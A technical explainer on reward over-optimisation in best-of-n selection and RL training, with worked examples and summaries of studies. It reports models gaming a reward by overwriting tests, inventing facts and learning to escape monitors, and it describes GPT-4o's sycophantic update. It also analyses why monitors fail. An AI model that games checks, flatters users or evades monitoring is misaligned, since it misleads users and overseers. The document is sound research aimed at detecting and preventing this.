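Best-of-n shows the effect most clearly because it selects only once, among finished outputs. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are worthless but get the top score of 1, apart from tiny differences that break ties. The quality of the other 99% is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the estimator scores them exactly right. This estimator does very well in an ordinary test, putting 98% of random pairs in the right order.

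With probability $0.99^n$, none of the n candidates is worthless, and the best of them has an expected quality of $n/(n+1)$. Otherwise the system picks a worthless one. The expected true quality is therefore

$$0.99^n \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}$$

| Candidates | KL divergence from the base model | Chance of picking a worthless output | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
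| 8 | 1.20 | 8% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

True quality peaks at 9 or 10 candidates and falls back to its starting level at about 70 candidates. The average score rises throughout this range, so a developer who watches only the score would keep adding candidates.

The KL divergence depends only on n. If $u$ is an output's percentile when all possible outputs are ranked by score, best-of-n makes that output $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen outputs. Among those outputs $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so

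$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This grows slowly, and no output becomes more than n times as likely. But with n = 64, selection can still raise the rate of a fault from 1% to 47%.

### The measured curves

Tracing such a curve with human ratings would take a huge number of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team used them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A small model then picked the best of n answers, and the large one measured the true quality of the pick. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality closely followed

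$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much selection helps at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the errors reduce that gain. The team chose this formula using results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. A larger base model gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

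According to the formula, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. If quality peaks at 64 candidates, it takes about 890,000 candidates to lose the whole gain. The measured decline is therefore much gentler than in the worked example, where the estimator's only errors are at the very top of the scale.

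Ordinary noise in the scores can't explain a decline in true quality. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point better than average. The other point is noise, but selecting for higher scores still raises expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

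More training data postpones the decline but raises the peak only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a stand-in for people that had 70 billion parameters and with up to 8,192 candidates. They trained the smaller reward models on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. In a simplified model where true quality follows a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that the gain is at most

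$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond the point where the two terms are equal, selecting harder can't raise this limit. Doubling the comparisons roughly doubles the number of candidates worth sampling. But even with $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. In the experiments, quality at the best n grew about as slowly as the theory predicts, although for the smallest reward models a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well as one in $\sqrt{\log M}$.

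### Finding the turning point

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study how to stop strengthening selection at the point where true quality peaks, which they call the hacking threshold. Beyond it, true quality falls while the score and the KL divergence keep rising.

Their main theorem is meant to show that there is at most one such peak. It covers methods in which stronger selection always favours higher scores, meaning that when selection gets stronger, both the factor by which an output's probability changes and the rate of change of its log-probability increase with its score. True quality must also be bounded. The theorem claims that, under these conditions, average true quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises as selection gets stronger.

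The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the true quality at score percentile $u$ is $u - u^{10} + u^{100}$, which meets all of the theorem's conditions. The average quality under best-of-n is then 0.42 with one candidate, 0.55 with 4, 0.45 with 30 and 0.58 with 100, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with the strength of selection.

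A weaker version does hold for best-of-n. If $q(u)$ is the true quality at percentile $u$ and changes smoothly, the slope of the average quality is

$$\frac{d}{dn}\,\mathbb{E}[q] = \int_0^1 q'(u)\,(-\log u)\,u^n\,du$$

As n grows, the factor $u^n$ shifts the weight towards high percentiles. If true quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls, the integral can change from positive to negative only once. So if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, average quality changes direction at most once as n grows.

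Khalaf and colleagues also give a test that predicts the pattern from whether quality rises or falls at each end of the score scale, but this test fails too. If true quality is $2 + u - 3u^2$, it rises at the bottom of the scale and falls at the top, so the test predicts that average quality will rise and then fall as candidates are added. Instead, the average drops from 1.50 with one candidate to 1.17 with two and keeps falling.

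The HedgeTune algorithm looks for the threshold using outputs that have both a score and a true rating. It converts the scores to percentiles and finds the n at which the slope of the average true rating is zero. In the worked example, it would find 9.5 and round it to a whole number. Since there can be more than one turning point, a builder would do better to compute the average true rating for every n of interest, which takes almost no extra work with the same data.

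The ratings are harder to get, and can come from people or from a judge too expensive for everyday use. A small random sample may not be enough, because if 1% of outputs are badly overrated, 100 random outputs have a 37% chance of including none of them. Rating the outputs that the system would pick is more efficient. In the worked example, when the system picks from 64 candidates, nearly half of its picks are worthless, so rating ten picks would almost certainly reveal the fault.

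A builder can also keep n fixed and give the score less influence over the choice. Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to $e^{w \cdot \text{score}}$, so the score has no effect when $w=0$, and a very large $w$ gives ordinary best-of-n. With scores converted to percentiles, HedgeTune raises $w$ until the score and true quality no longer correlate among the chosen outputs.

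Best-of-Poisson varies the number of candidates instead. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and picks the highest-scoring of that many outputs. If the scores are percentiles, this is almost the same as sampling from the tilted distribution, which has the lowest KL divergence for a given average score. Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher at the same average score. The method is practical for a builder because only $\mu$ needs tuning. It doesn't prevent over-optimisation, because the tilted distribution also favours outputs whose scores are too high.

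In a controlled test, the team took 60,000 summaries of one text and reversed the relation between score and quality among the top-scoring ones. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best $w$ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% in true quality with around 50 or more candidates.

A second test used reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, to score 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. Where true quality rose and then fell, tuning n, $\mu$ or $w$ kept it at or near the peak. Where a reward model was always misaligned with true quality, the best choice was to ignore it. A larger reward model, AlpacaRM, defined true quality throughout, so these results show what tuning can achieve when the ratings are right. If the ratings have the same faults as the score, HedgeTune will recommend too many candidates.

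### Limiting how much the score can do

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that best-of-n can be suboptimal and proposes a pessimistic alternative. Pessimistic selection treats a very high score as a possible mistake and limits how much selection can raise any output's probability. Under suitable conditions, the proposed method does not get worse as the number of candidates grows.

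Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, use a version that multiplies the probability of an output with score $s$ by

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{s-c}{\gamma}\right)$$

The builder sets $\gamma$, and the cut-off $c$ is then whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. A penalty on KL divergence makes the weights grow exponentially with the score. The chi-squared penalty used here penalizes large changes in probability more heavily, so the weights grow only linearly.

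In the worked example, $\gamma = 0.03$ gives a cut-off of 0.76 and makes the top-scoring outputs 7.9 times as likely as before. The worthless outputs then make up 8% of the picks, and the average true quality is 0.85. This average is slightly better than the best result of ordinary best-of-n, and it stays the same however many candidates the model writes. But a poor choice of $\gamma$ loses much of the benefit, so true ratings are still useful for setting it.

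Too much pessimism makes a system reject answers that are better but slightly unusual. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) raises this problem and tests a milder form of pessimism on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. As candidates were added, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell, while the paper reports steady improvement with its own method. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) proposes another method, which reduced the decline on the datasets where one occurred and needed less computation than ordinary best-of-n.

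### Selecting under two imperfect scores

Many systems discard the candidates that a safety filter rejects, then return the remaining one that a reward model scores highest. Wachi and colleagues show that selecting by reward can undo some of the filter's protection. The filter lets a few unsafe answers through, and if the reward model tends to overrate those, generating more candidates makes the system more likely to return an unsafe answer.

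In the simulation, 39% of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe but pass it, and the filter rejects the rest. The unsafe answers that pass have a lower true reward than the safe ones, but the errors in their scores are five times as large, so some score very high. Picking the highest-scoring answer that passes raises the share of returned answers that are unsafe from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the answers that pass keeps the share near 2.3%.

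The team then generated 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. Llama Guard filtered the answers, a reward model ranked those that passed, and a separate classifier judged whether the returned answers were unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256, while with Skywork it fell to 6.8%. The candidates and the filter were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. With 256 candidates, the system returned an unsafe answer because no safe one had passed the filter in only 1.6% of cases. In a further 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, safe answers had passed, but an unsafe one scored higher.

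With Beaver, the pessimistic method kept the unsafe share closer to its starting level. With Skywork, the unsafe share was 8.7%, worse than with ordinary best-of-n, because the method relied less on a ranking that happened to favour safe answers. Pessimism limits the damage from a bad ranking but gives up some of the benefit of a good one, and it can't remove unsafe answers that the filter let through.

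A filter's error rate on ordinary outputs can therefore be misleading in a system that also ranks them. A builder should measure how many unsafe answers the filter misses among the answers the reward model ranks highest.

### Metric inflation in translation

Translation is useful for measuring over-optimisation because researchers can choose a translation with one automatic metric and check it with others that work differently. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quit While You're Ahead*, using three translation models and the 2024 and 2025 test sets of WMT, an annual translation competition. Each model wrote up to 512 candidates per source text, and the researchers chose the one that scored highest on CometKiwi, which estimates quality without a reference translation.

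The paper's method, QUIT, stops this search early. It generates candidates in batches of 8 and records the best score after each batch. At the end of every window of 4, 8 or 16 batches, it stops if the best score changed by 0.001 or less within that window, and returns the best candidate so far.

The table gives results for Hy-MT2, a specialised translation model, on the 2024 test set. ChrF++ counts the characters and words that a translation shares with a human reference. GEMBA uses a large language model to list the errors in a translation, and scores nearer zero are better. Lower MetricX scores are also better.

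| Search | Speed-up | CometKiwi (used to choose) | ChrF++ | XCOMET-XXL | MetricX | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUIT, window of 4 | 9.2 | 0.829 | 48.77 | 0.881 | 2.98 | −2.03 |
| QUIT, window of 8 | 4.1 | 0.832 | 48.54 | 0.882 | 2.96 | −2.06 |
| QUIT, window of 16 | 1.9 | 0.834 | 48.19 | 0.882 | 2.96 | −2.16 |
| All 512 candidates | 1 | 0.837 | 47.67 | 0.880 | 2.98 | −2.37 |

The translations' CometKiwi scores rose as the search went on. But the full search did worse on all four other metrics than stopping with a window of 8. The differences were tiny on XCOMET-XXL and MetricX, and clearer on ChrF++ and GEMBA.

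The other results show how related metrics can hide the problem. Three models and two test sets give six comparisons between a window of 8 and the full search. The full search did better on XCOMET-XXL and MetricX in five of the six, but worse on ChrF++ in five. GEMBA was evenly split. XCOMET-XXL belongs to the same family of metrics as CometKiwi, and MetricX is also a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, so they probably share some of CometKiwi's mistakes. ChrF++ has a different weakness, because it penalises good translations that use different words from the reference. Without human ratings, we can't tell how much of the gain on the learned metrics is real. The same doubt applies to Koneru and colleagues' reranker, which scored better only on the metric it had used to choose.

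The team also tested minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate most similar on average to all the others. With this method, the full search and a window of 8 gave almost identical results for Hy-MT2 on every metric. This may be because a candidate that benefits from an odd mistake in the metric still isn't picked unless many other candidates resemble it.

With a window of 8, QUIT made selection by CometKiwi 3.4 to 4.1 times as fast, and minimum Bayes risk decoding 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast. Most quality scores stayed within the team's margin for equivalence. Nearly all the time saved came from writing fewer candidates. In full minimum Bayes risk decoding, writing the candidates took 53.5 of the 54.9 seconds per source text.

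QUIT reduces over-optimisation only as a side effect, because its decision to stop depends on the score and not on quality. In the worked example, if a worthless output got the top score, QUIT would stop and return it, because no later candidate could beat it by more than a tiny amount. The stability of the score also only weakly predicts the loss from stopping early. For selection by CometKiwi, it ranked that loss with an accuracy of about 0.16, on a scale where 0 means a random ranking and 1 a perfect one.

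### From finished outputs to single tokens

Nearly all of these measurements concern finished outputs, but one result also applies in theory to token-level steering. Steering with exact values samples from the tilted distribution over finished texts, and Aouad and colleagues tested that distribution directly by reweighting 8,192 finished answers per prompt. Its peak quality depended on the amount of training data in the same way as that of best-of-n. Even with exact values, therefore, steering will favour finished texts that the score overrates.

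Real steering adds errors in judging prefixes, and nobody has measured comparable curves for it. Gao and colleagues list steering and beam search among the methods still to be tested. Wachi and colleagues' theory requires independently sampled, finished candidates. They suspect, but don't claim to have shown, that repeated steering may amplify a filter's errors more than best-of-n does. The theorems and formulas for the hacking threshold also apply only to selection among finished outputs.

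The suspicion is reasonable. Suppose a system writes a text in ten blocks and picks the best of 8 candidates for each block. It generates as many tokens as picking the best of 8 whole texts, but its KL divergence from the base model can be ten times as large, at 12.0 instead of 1.20. Picking among whole texts would require about 460,000 candidates to reach 12.0. If the estimator gives 1% of blocks an undeserved top score, 55% of the steered texts contain at least one such block, compared with 10% of the unsteered ones. However, a larger KL divergence doesn't necessarily mean more over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that different methods need very different amounts of KL divergence for the same gain, and they advise against using it to compare methods.

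There is little direct evidence on steering, but it also suggests that relying too heavily on a score can lower quality. In ARGS, the reward of the finished answers fell when the weight on the score became too high, and guided search in mathematics lost its lead over plain repeated sampling as the number of samples grew. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests robots that select among candidate actions using an imperfect predictor of their outcomes. In one group of tasks, chosen because it showed the effect strongly, the share completed safely fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Over all 60 test cases, the share rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% for a perfect predictor. The imperfect predictor usually led to a smaller gain, and the share fell only in some tasks.

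### Detecting the fault

A builder can look for over-optimisation by increasing the strength of selection in steps and rating the results with an evaluator that was not used for steering. If the score keeps rising while the ratings level off or fall, selection has gone too far. The evaluator should be of a different kind from the estimator, because two reward models trained on the same comparisons will often make the same mistakes. A few hundred human ratings are a useful check on any automatic evaluator.

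The builder doesn't need new outputs for each value of n. If the model has written $N$ outputs for a prompt, and the system picks the best of n drawn at random from them, the output ranked $i$-th from the bottom wins with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\bigg/\binom{N}{n}$$

Weighting the ratings by these probabilities gives the expected quality for every $n$ up to $N$. With 256 outputs and $n = 64$, the top-scoring output is selected 25% of the time and the next one 19%. One of the top 16 is selected 99% of the time, so a builder can check this setting by rating only those 16 for each prompt. Rating a random sample of all the outputs gives the quality without selection.

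*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes auditing a score before deployment by checking its accuracy among the highest-scoring outputs, where accuracy matters most. The paper stresses that the audit needs independent true ratings, and warns that someone could use the same check to exploit a weak reward model.

Comparisons should use the same total amount of computation, including what the estimator uses. A steered system that writes ten times as many tokens may beat ordinary writing and still do worse than best-of-n or a majority vote given the same computation. To isolate the effect of the score, the builder can keep the candidates fixed and change only the rule for choosing among them. For this comparison, Wachi and colleagues chose at random among the answers that passed the filter. If choosing by score gives worse results than choosing at random from the same candidates, the ranking is harmful.

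Length and repetition can reveal a fault before any ratings arrive. Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. A builder should therefore plot two measures of the chosen outputs against the strength of selection: their average length and the share of four-word phrases that occur more than once. Longer answers may be better, so a rise in length is only a warning. To check, the builder can have raters compare steered and unsteered answers of about the same length. If the advantage of steering disappears in those pairs, the score was probably rewarding length.

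## Training a model on the score that watches it

Training a model on the score changes its weights, so the model keeps producing the kind of text that a faulty estimator overrated, even after the estimator is removed. Using the score only to select outputs leaves the base model unchanged, so removing the estimator restores the original output distribution.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the estimator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with above-average scores become more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. If the estimator overrates a rare kind of answer, the model writes it more often after each step, which can give training more chances to reinforce it. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely, but training has no such fixed limit.

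### When kept outputs become training data

A builder can train on a score without meaning to. Suppose a service writes 8 answers to each request, shows the one with the highest score and saves it in a log. Later, the builder fine-tunes the model on the log because it holds the best answers. If the model learns to imitate the log exactly, a single answer from the new model is equivalent to the highest-scoring of 8 from the old one.

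The effect multiplies if the service keeps selecting and training. The chance that one output of the original model falls below score percentile $u$ is $u$. For the best of 8 outputs it is $u^8$, and for the best of 8 outputs from the retrained model it is $(u^8)^8 = u^{64}$. After $k$ rounds of training, a single output from the model is like the best of $8^k$ original outputs.

The next table applies this to the estimator from the last section's example, which scores 99% of outputs correctly and gives the top score to the other 1%, which are worthless. The table describes single outputs written with the estimator switched off.

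| Rounds of training | Equivalent selection from the original model | Worthless outputs | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | Best of 8 | 8% | 0.82 |
| 2 | Best of 64 | 47% | 0.52 |
| 3 | Best of 512 | 99% | 0.01 |

The first round is a real improvement, which would encourage the builder to repeat it. In practice the decline would be slower, because models imitate imperfectly and builders usually mix in other data.

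A monitor that only interrupts bad outputs can still change the model if the model is later trained on the outputs that finished. Suppose 5% of outputs contain an error. The monitor always catches the kind of error found in 4% of outputs and always misses the kind found in the other 1%. A model that learns to imitate the finished outputs will make errors in about 1% of its own, all of the kind the monitor misses. The model has improved, but the share of errors the monitor catches has fallen from 80% to zero. A builder who looks only at the number of alarms would wrongly conclude that the errors had disappeared.

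Even when a filter's labels are correct, a model can still learn to cheat. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the test, without solving them. In one experiment, they excluded every answer that met their definition of cheating from the learning signal, but the model still learned to cheat in four of ten runs. The definition covered only answers that successfully overwrote the test and did not solve the problem. Answers that overwrote the test and also solved the problem stayed in, so training continued to reinforce the overwriting.

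### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a flawed quality signal affected GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, by OpenAI's count.

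OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

Changing how much weight each signal gets can reverse a model's preferences, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest reply scores 0.90 and the flattering one 0.64. If the main signal has only 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.70.

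OpenAI wrote in its first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who asks whether to quit a job can reward an encouraging reply long before learning whether the advice was good.

The checks before release missed the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But that trial also measured thumbs ratings, along with users' preferences between replies and usage patterns, so it probably shared the new reward's weakness. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. OpenAI has not published an experiment separating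 the effects of the changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

### Probes as a reward for corrections

Training on a probe's score can also work well. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, to correct its own factual errors. The model writes a long answer, one probe finds the checkable claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be invented. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system prompts the model in a separate exchange to keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it. Two more probes score the withdrawals and corrections, and these scores are the main part of the reward. A copy of the original model also checks that each reply is readable and specific.

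Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the probes' training data, using web search to check facts. Grading the first 300 steps of the language model's training cost about $3,800 with the probes, while the team estimated that using Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

During training, the probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, rather than from the model being trained, as the copy processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore change its score only by writing something different. A penalty on KL divergence also limited its drift.

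At the end, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. For each flagged claim, it wrote 32 possible replies and used the probes to choose one. The counts below are averages over three runs, calculated from the team's results.

| Stage | Invented claims per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model writing alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
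| Corrections placed in the text as the model writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Errors that the corrections resolve subtracted | 7.4 | 13 points |

The 35 points come from the model making fewer false claims after reading its own corrections. The original model already achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same probes and with corrections placed in its text, so training accounts for a little under half of the 58% reduction. Choosing among 32 replies added only one or two points.

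A hallucination can also count as "resolved" without the reader getting the right fact. The system corrected 22% of the hallucinations that the probes caught, withdrew 36%, and handled the remaining 42% badly.

A model can reduce its errors by making fewer claims, so the team counted them. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer when writing alone, compared with 63.6 for the original. With corrections in the text, the number fell to 59.1, which explains a small part of the drop in errors. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs, so training does not seem to have lowered their general quality. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, except on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

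The reward probes still ranked replies correctly after training. The replies selected with them were just as successful when the probes read the trained model instead of the frozen copy. The alarm probe, whose score was not part of the reward, detected about 62% of the original model's hallucinations and 61% of the trained model's.

One clear side effect of training was that the model abandoned almost every correct claim that the alarm probe wrongly flagged. The original model kept 29% to 43% of these claims, depending on the run. The reward gave no credit for keeping a claim, so the model learned to abandon whatever was flagged. This affected about one correct claim per answer, and the 58% figure already counts these cases as new errors. In about 3% of answers, a wrong correction near the start led the model to keep contradicting itself.

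Gemini labeled the probes' training data and also graded the final answers, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently could look like an improvement. The team audited labels by hand to reduce this risk. An earlier version of the project used a language model's written ratings as the reward, and the model trained on those ratings hallucinated more than before. Prasad and colleagues blame the rating model's poor ability to tell good corrections from bad ones. They also warn that with further training, the model might learn to evade even a probe that reads a frozen copy of the model.

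### Penalties on a model that can cheat

Wong and colleagues studied a harder problem, in which a monitor has to discourage the model from earning reward by doing the wrong thing. They trained Qwen3-4B in three settings, with ten runs for each arrangement. In programming, the model could overwrite the test. In medical chat, it earned half the full reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In biographies, the reward gave detail double weight, so the model could increase its reward by inventing facts.

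In the first experiment, researchers penalised models for suspected cheating in programming, using either a probe or a language model as judge to detect it. Most runs still ended in cheating, and the models learned to escape detection.

A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work as a monitor. Qwen3-235B was about 86% accurate on a test set and GLM 5.1 about 85%, but models trained with GLM as the judge solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen.

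Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors with accuracies of 70% and 90% by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. These did as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. The model can't learn to exploit random mistakes, because no way of writing makes them more likely.

A calculation helps to separate the number of mistakes from their pattern. Code that compiles earns 0.5 and passing the test earns another 3.0, so successful cheating earns 3.5. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time when cheating begins to spread, so it earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.55 on average. If $P$ is the penalty, $r$ the share of cheating that the monitor catches and $f$ its false alarm rate, honesty pays better when

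$$P\,(r-f) > 3.5 - 1.55 = 1.95$$

The standard penalty was 3.0. Wong and colleagues did the calculation for the 90% monitor, and the other rows show the same calculation for the monitors as they performed before training.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Cheating caught | False alarms | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
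| Random errors | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

With the probe, cheating always got more reward than honesty, and with the judge it got about the same. These two monitors therefore failed partly because they missed too much cheating at the start, which their overall accuracy doesn't show. But this can't be the whole explanation. The artificial monitor with 70% accuracy left cheating with about the same advantage as the probe did, yet it performed at least as well as the real monitors, so the pattern of errors seems to matter too.

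The formula also explains why light penalties did not prevent cheating at all in the experiments. When the penalty is half the standard size, cheating still earns a reward of 2.0 under a perfect monitor, compared with 1.55 for honesty. Heavier penalties suppressed cheating better but put more pressure on the monitor. When the penalty was twice the standard size and rose in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into worthless answers that avoided the penalty.

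Wong and colleagues then redesigned the monitoring for the two other settings. They lowered the threshold so that the monitor flagged more answers, replaced some of the hardest training examples with easier ones, and used a stronger judge. With the probe, they excluded flagged answers from the learning signal instead of penalising them.

In medical chat, the redesigned probe cut the rate of agreeing with wrong diagnoses by 22 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, and the redesigned judge cut it by 23. Both brought the rate down to the level of models trained without the faulty reward. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge did not lower it. In a test before training, the redesigned probe caught 75% of the bad answers, up from 18%, but it also flagged 48% of the good ones. Interrupting nearly half of the good answers would be unacceptable in a live service,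 but training can discard them and still have enough left to learn from.

The biography results were mixed. The table gives average scores for new subjects on a scale from 0 to 1. Detail measures the number of claims, correctness is the share of those claims that Wikipedia supports, and quality is a language model's overall rating.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
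| Equal weights, no monitor | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Double weight on detail, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Double weight, first judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Double weight, redesigned judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Double weight, first probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Double weight, redesigned probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The redesigned judge stopped the model from filling biographies with invented facts, but correctness stayed well below the 0.49 achieved with equal weights. The redesigned probe made little difference. It caught 68% of bad biographies in the test before training, but only about 30% of those the model wrote once the problem began to spread. Wong and colleagues chose the final probe thresholds using labelled examples from the same settings, including bad answers from models that had already learned to cheat. A developer who does not yet know what the cheating will look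 like would probably get weaker results.

The biographies also show how a total score can mislead. The total adds up detail, correctness and quality, and subtracts a small penalty for overly simple text. The unmonitored model invents most of its facts but scores 1.46, higher than the 1.25 for the model trained with the redesigned judge.

### Why the two studies got different results

Wong and colleagues trained their biography probe on labelled data from Obeso and colleagues, and Prasad and colleagues used the same team's prompts. Yet one of these two teams reduced hallucinations, while the other's probe barely affected them.

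| | Prasad and colleagues | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Mainly the probes' scores for corrections | A flawed reward, minus a penalty or with flagged answers excluded |
| Model whose activations the probe read | A frozen copy of the original | The model being trained |
| Training steps | 360 | 400, or 200 for biographies |
| Samples per step | 32,768 short corrections | 256 full answers |
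| AUC of the probe for invented facts | 0.94 on single claims | 0.68 on whole biographies |

The most important difference is probably what the models were rewarded for. Wong and colleagues' models could get more reward by cheating, so answers that cheated without raising an alarm were rewarded especially well. In the other study, the model got no reward for inventing facts and could get a high score directly by making a good correction.

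The frozen copy may also have helped. After Wong and colleagues trained a model against a probe, the probe gave the same text a lower score when applied to the trained model than when applied to the original. Using a frozen copy rules out that change. It would not have been enough for biographies, though, because excluding flagged answers also kept the probe's readings stable in the programming tests, yet the redesigned biography probe failed even with that method.

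Training length explains less than the step counts suggest. Prasad and colleagues processed about 11.8 million corrections, compared with about 100,000 answers in a 400-step run, so their favourable result isn't simply due to training on little data. But these totals don't measure how hard each team optimised the score, because Prasad and colleagues used a much lower learning rate and a stronger KL penalty. The models and probe quality also differed. Neither study varied these factors one at a time between the two set-ups, so the ranking given here is a judgement, not a measured result.

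### Choosing safeguards

A builder who wants to use a probe's score as a reward should run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. For a model with 12 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, the copy takes about 24 gigabytes of memory during training. If the probe still ranks outputs well on the trained model, as it did for Prasad and colleagues, the builder can delete the copy after training. Using a frozen copy doesn't prevent the probe from overrating some text, and a frozen probe may become less accurate as the model's writing moves away from the examples the probe was trained on.

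Another safeguard is a separate scorer that takes no part in training. The builder must not use it in the reward, to filter training data or to choose which version to release. Saving 20 versions of a model and releasing the one with the fewest alarms is best-of-20 selection on the scorer that was supposed to be independent. If the builder uses a score to select which outputs to save from a live service, the saved outputs should include a record of that score, so that nobody later trains on them without knowing how they were selected. The builder should also save a random sample of unselected outputs for comparison.

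As with selection, the separate scorer should also be of a different kind from the one being optimised. After training against the Qwen judge, Wong and colleagues tested three judges that had not been used in the training. The Qwen judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and that of the others by 30% to 34%. A different language model with the same instructions was therefore only slightly more independent. A search of reliable sources or a program that runs the code is a better choice.

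Retraining the scorer on the model's latest outputs can restore some of its accuracy. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating answers from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, none ended in cheating, and the probe's scores stayed stable. In new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training data, the probe also suppressed cheating, but its scores for the same text fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. A builder would therefore have to retrain the scorer during each run, with new labels each time. Those labels must come from a trusted source, because a scorer trained on its own earlier scores will repeat its mistakes.

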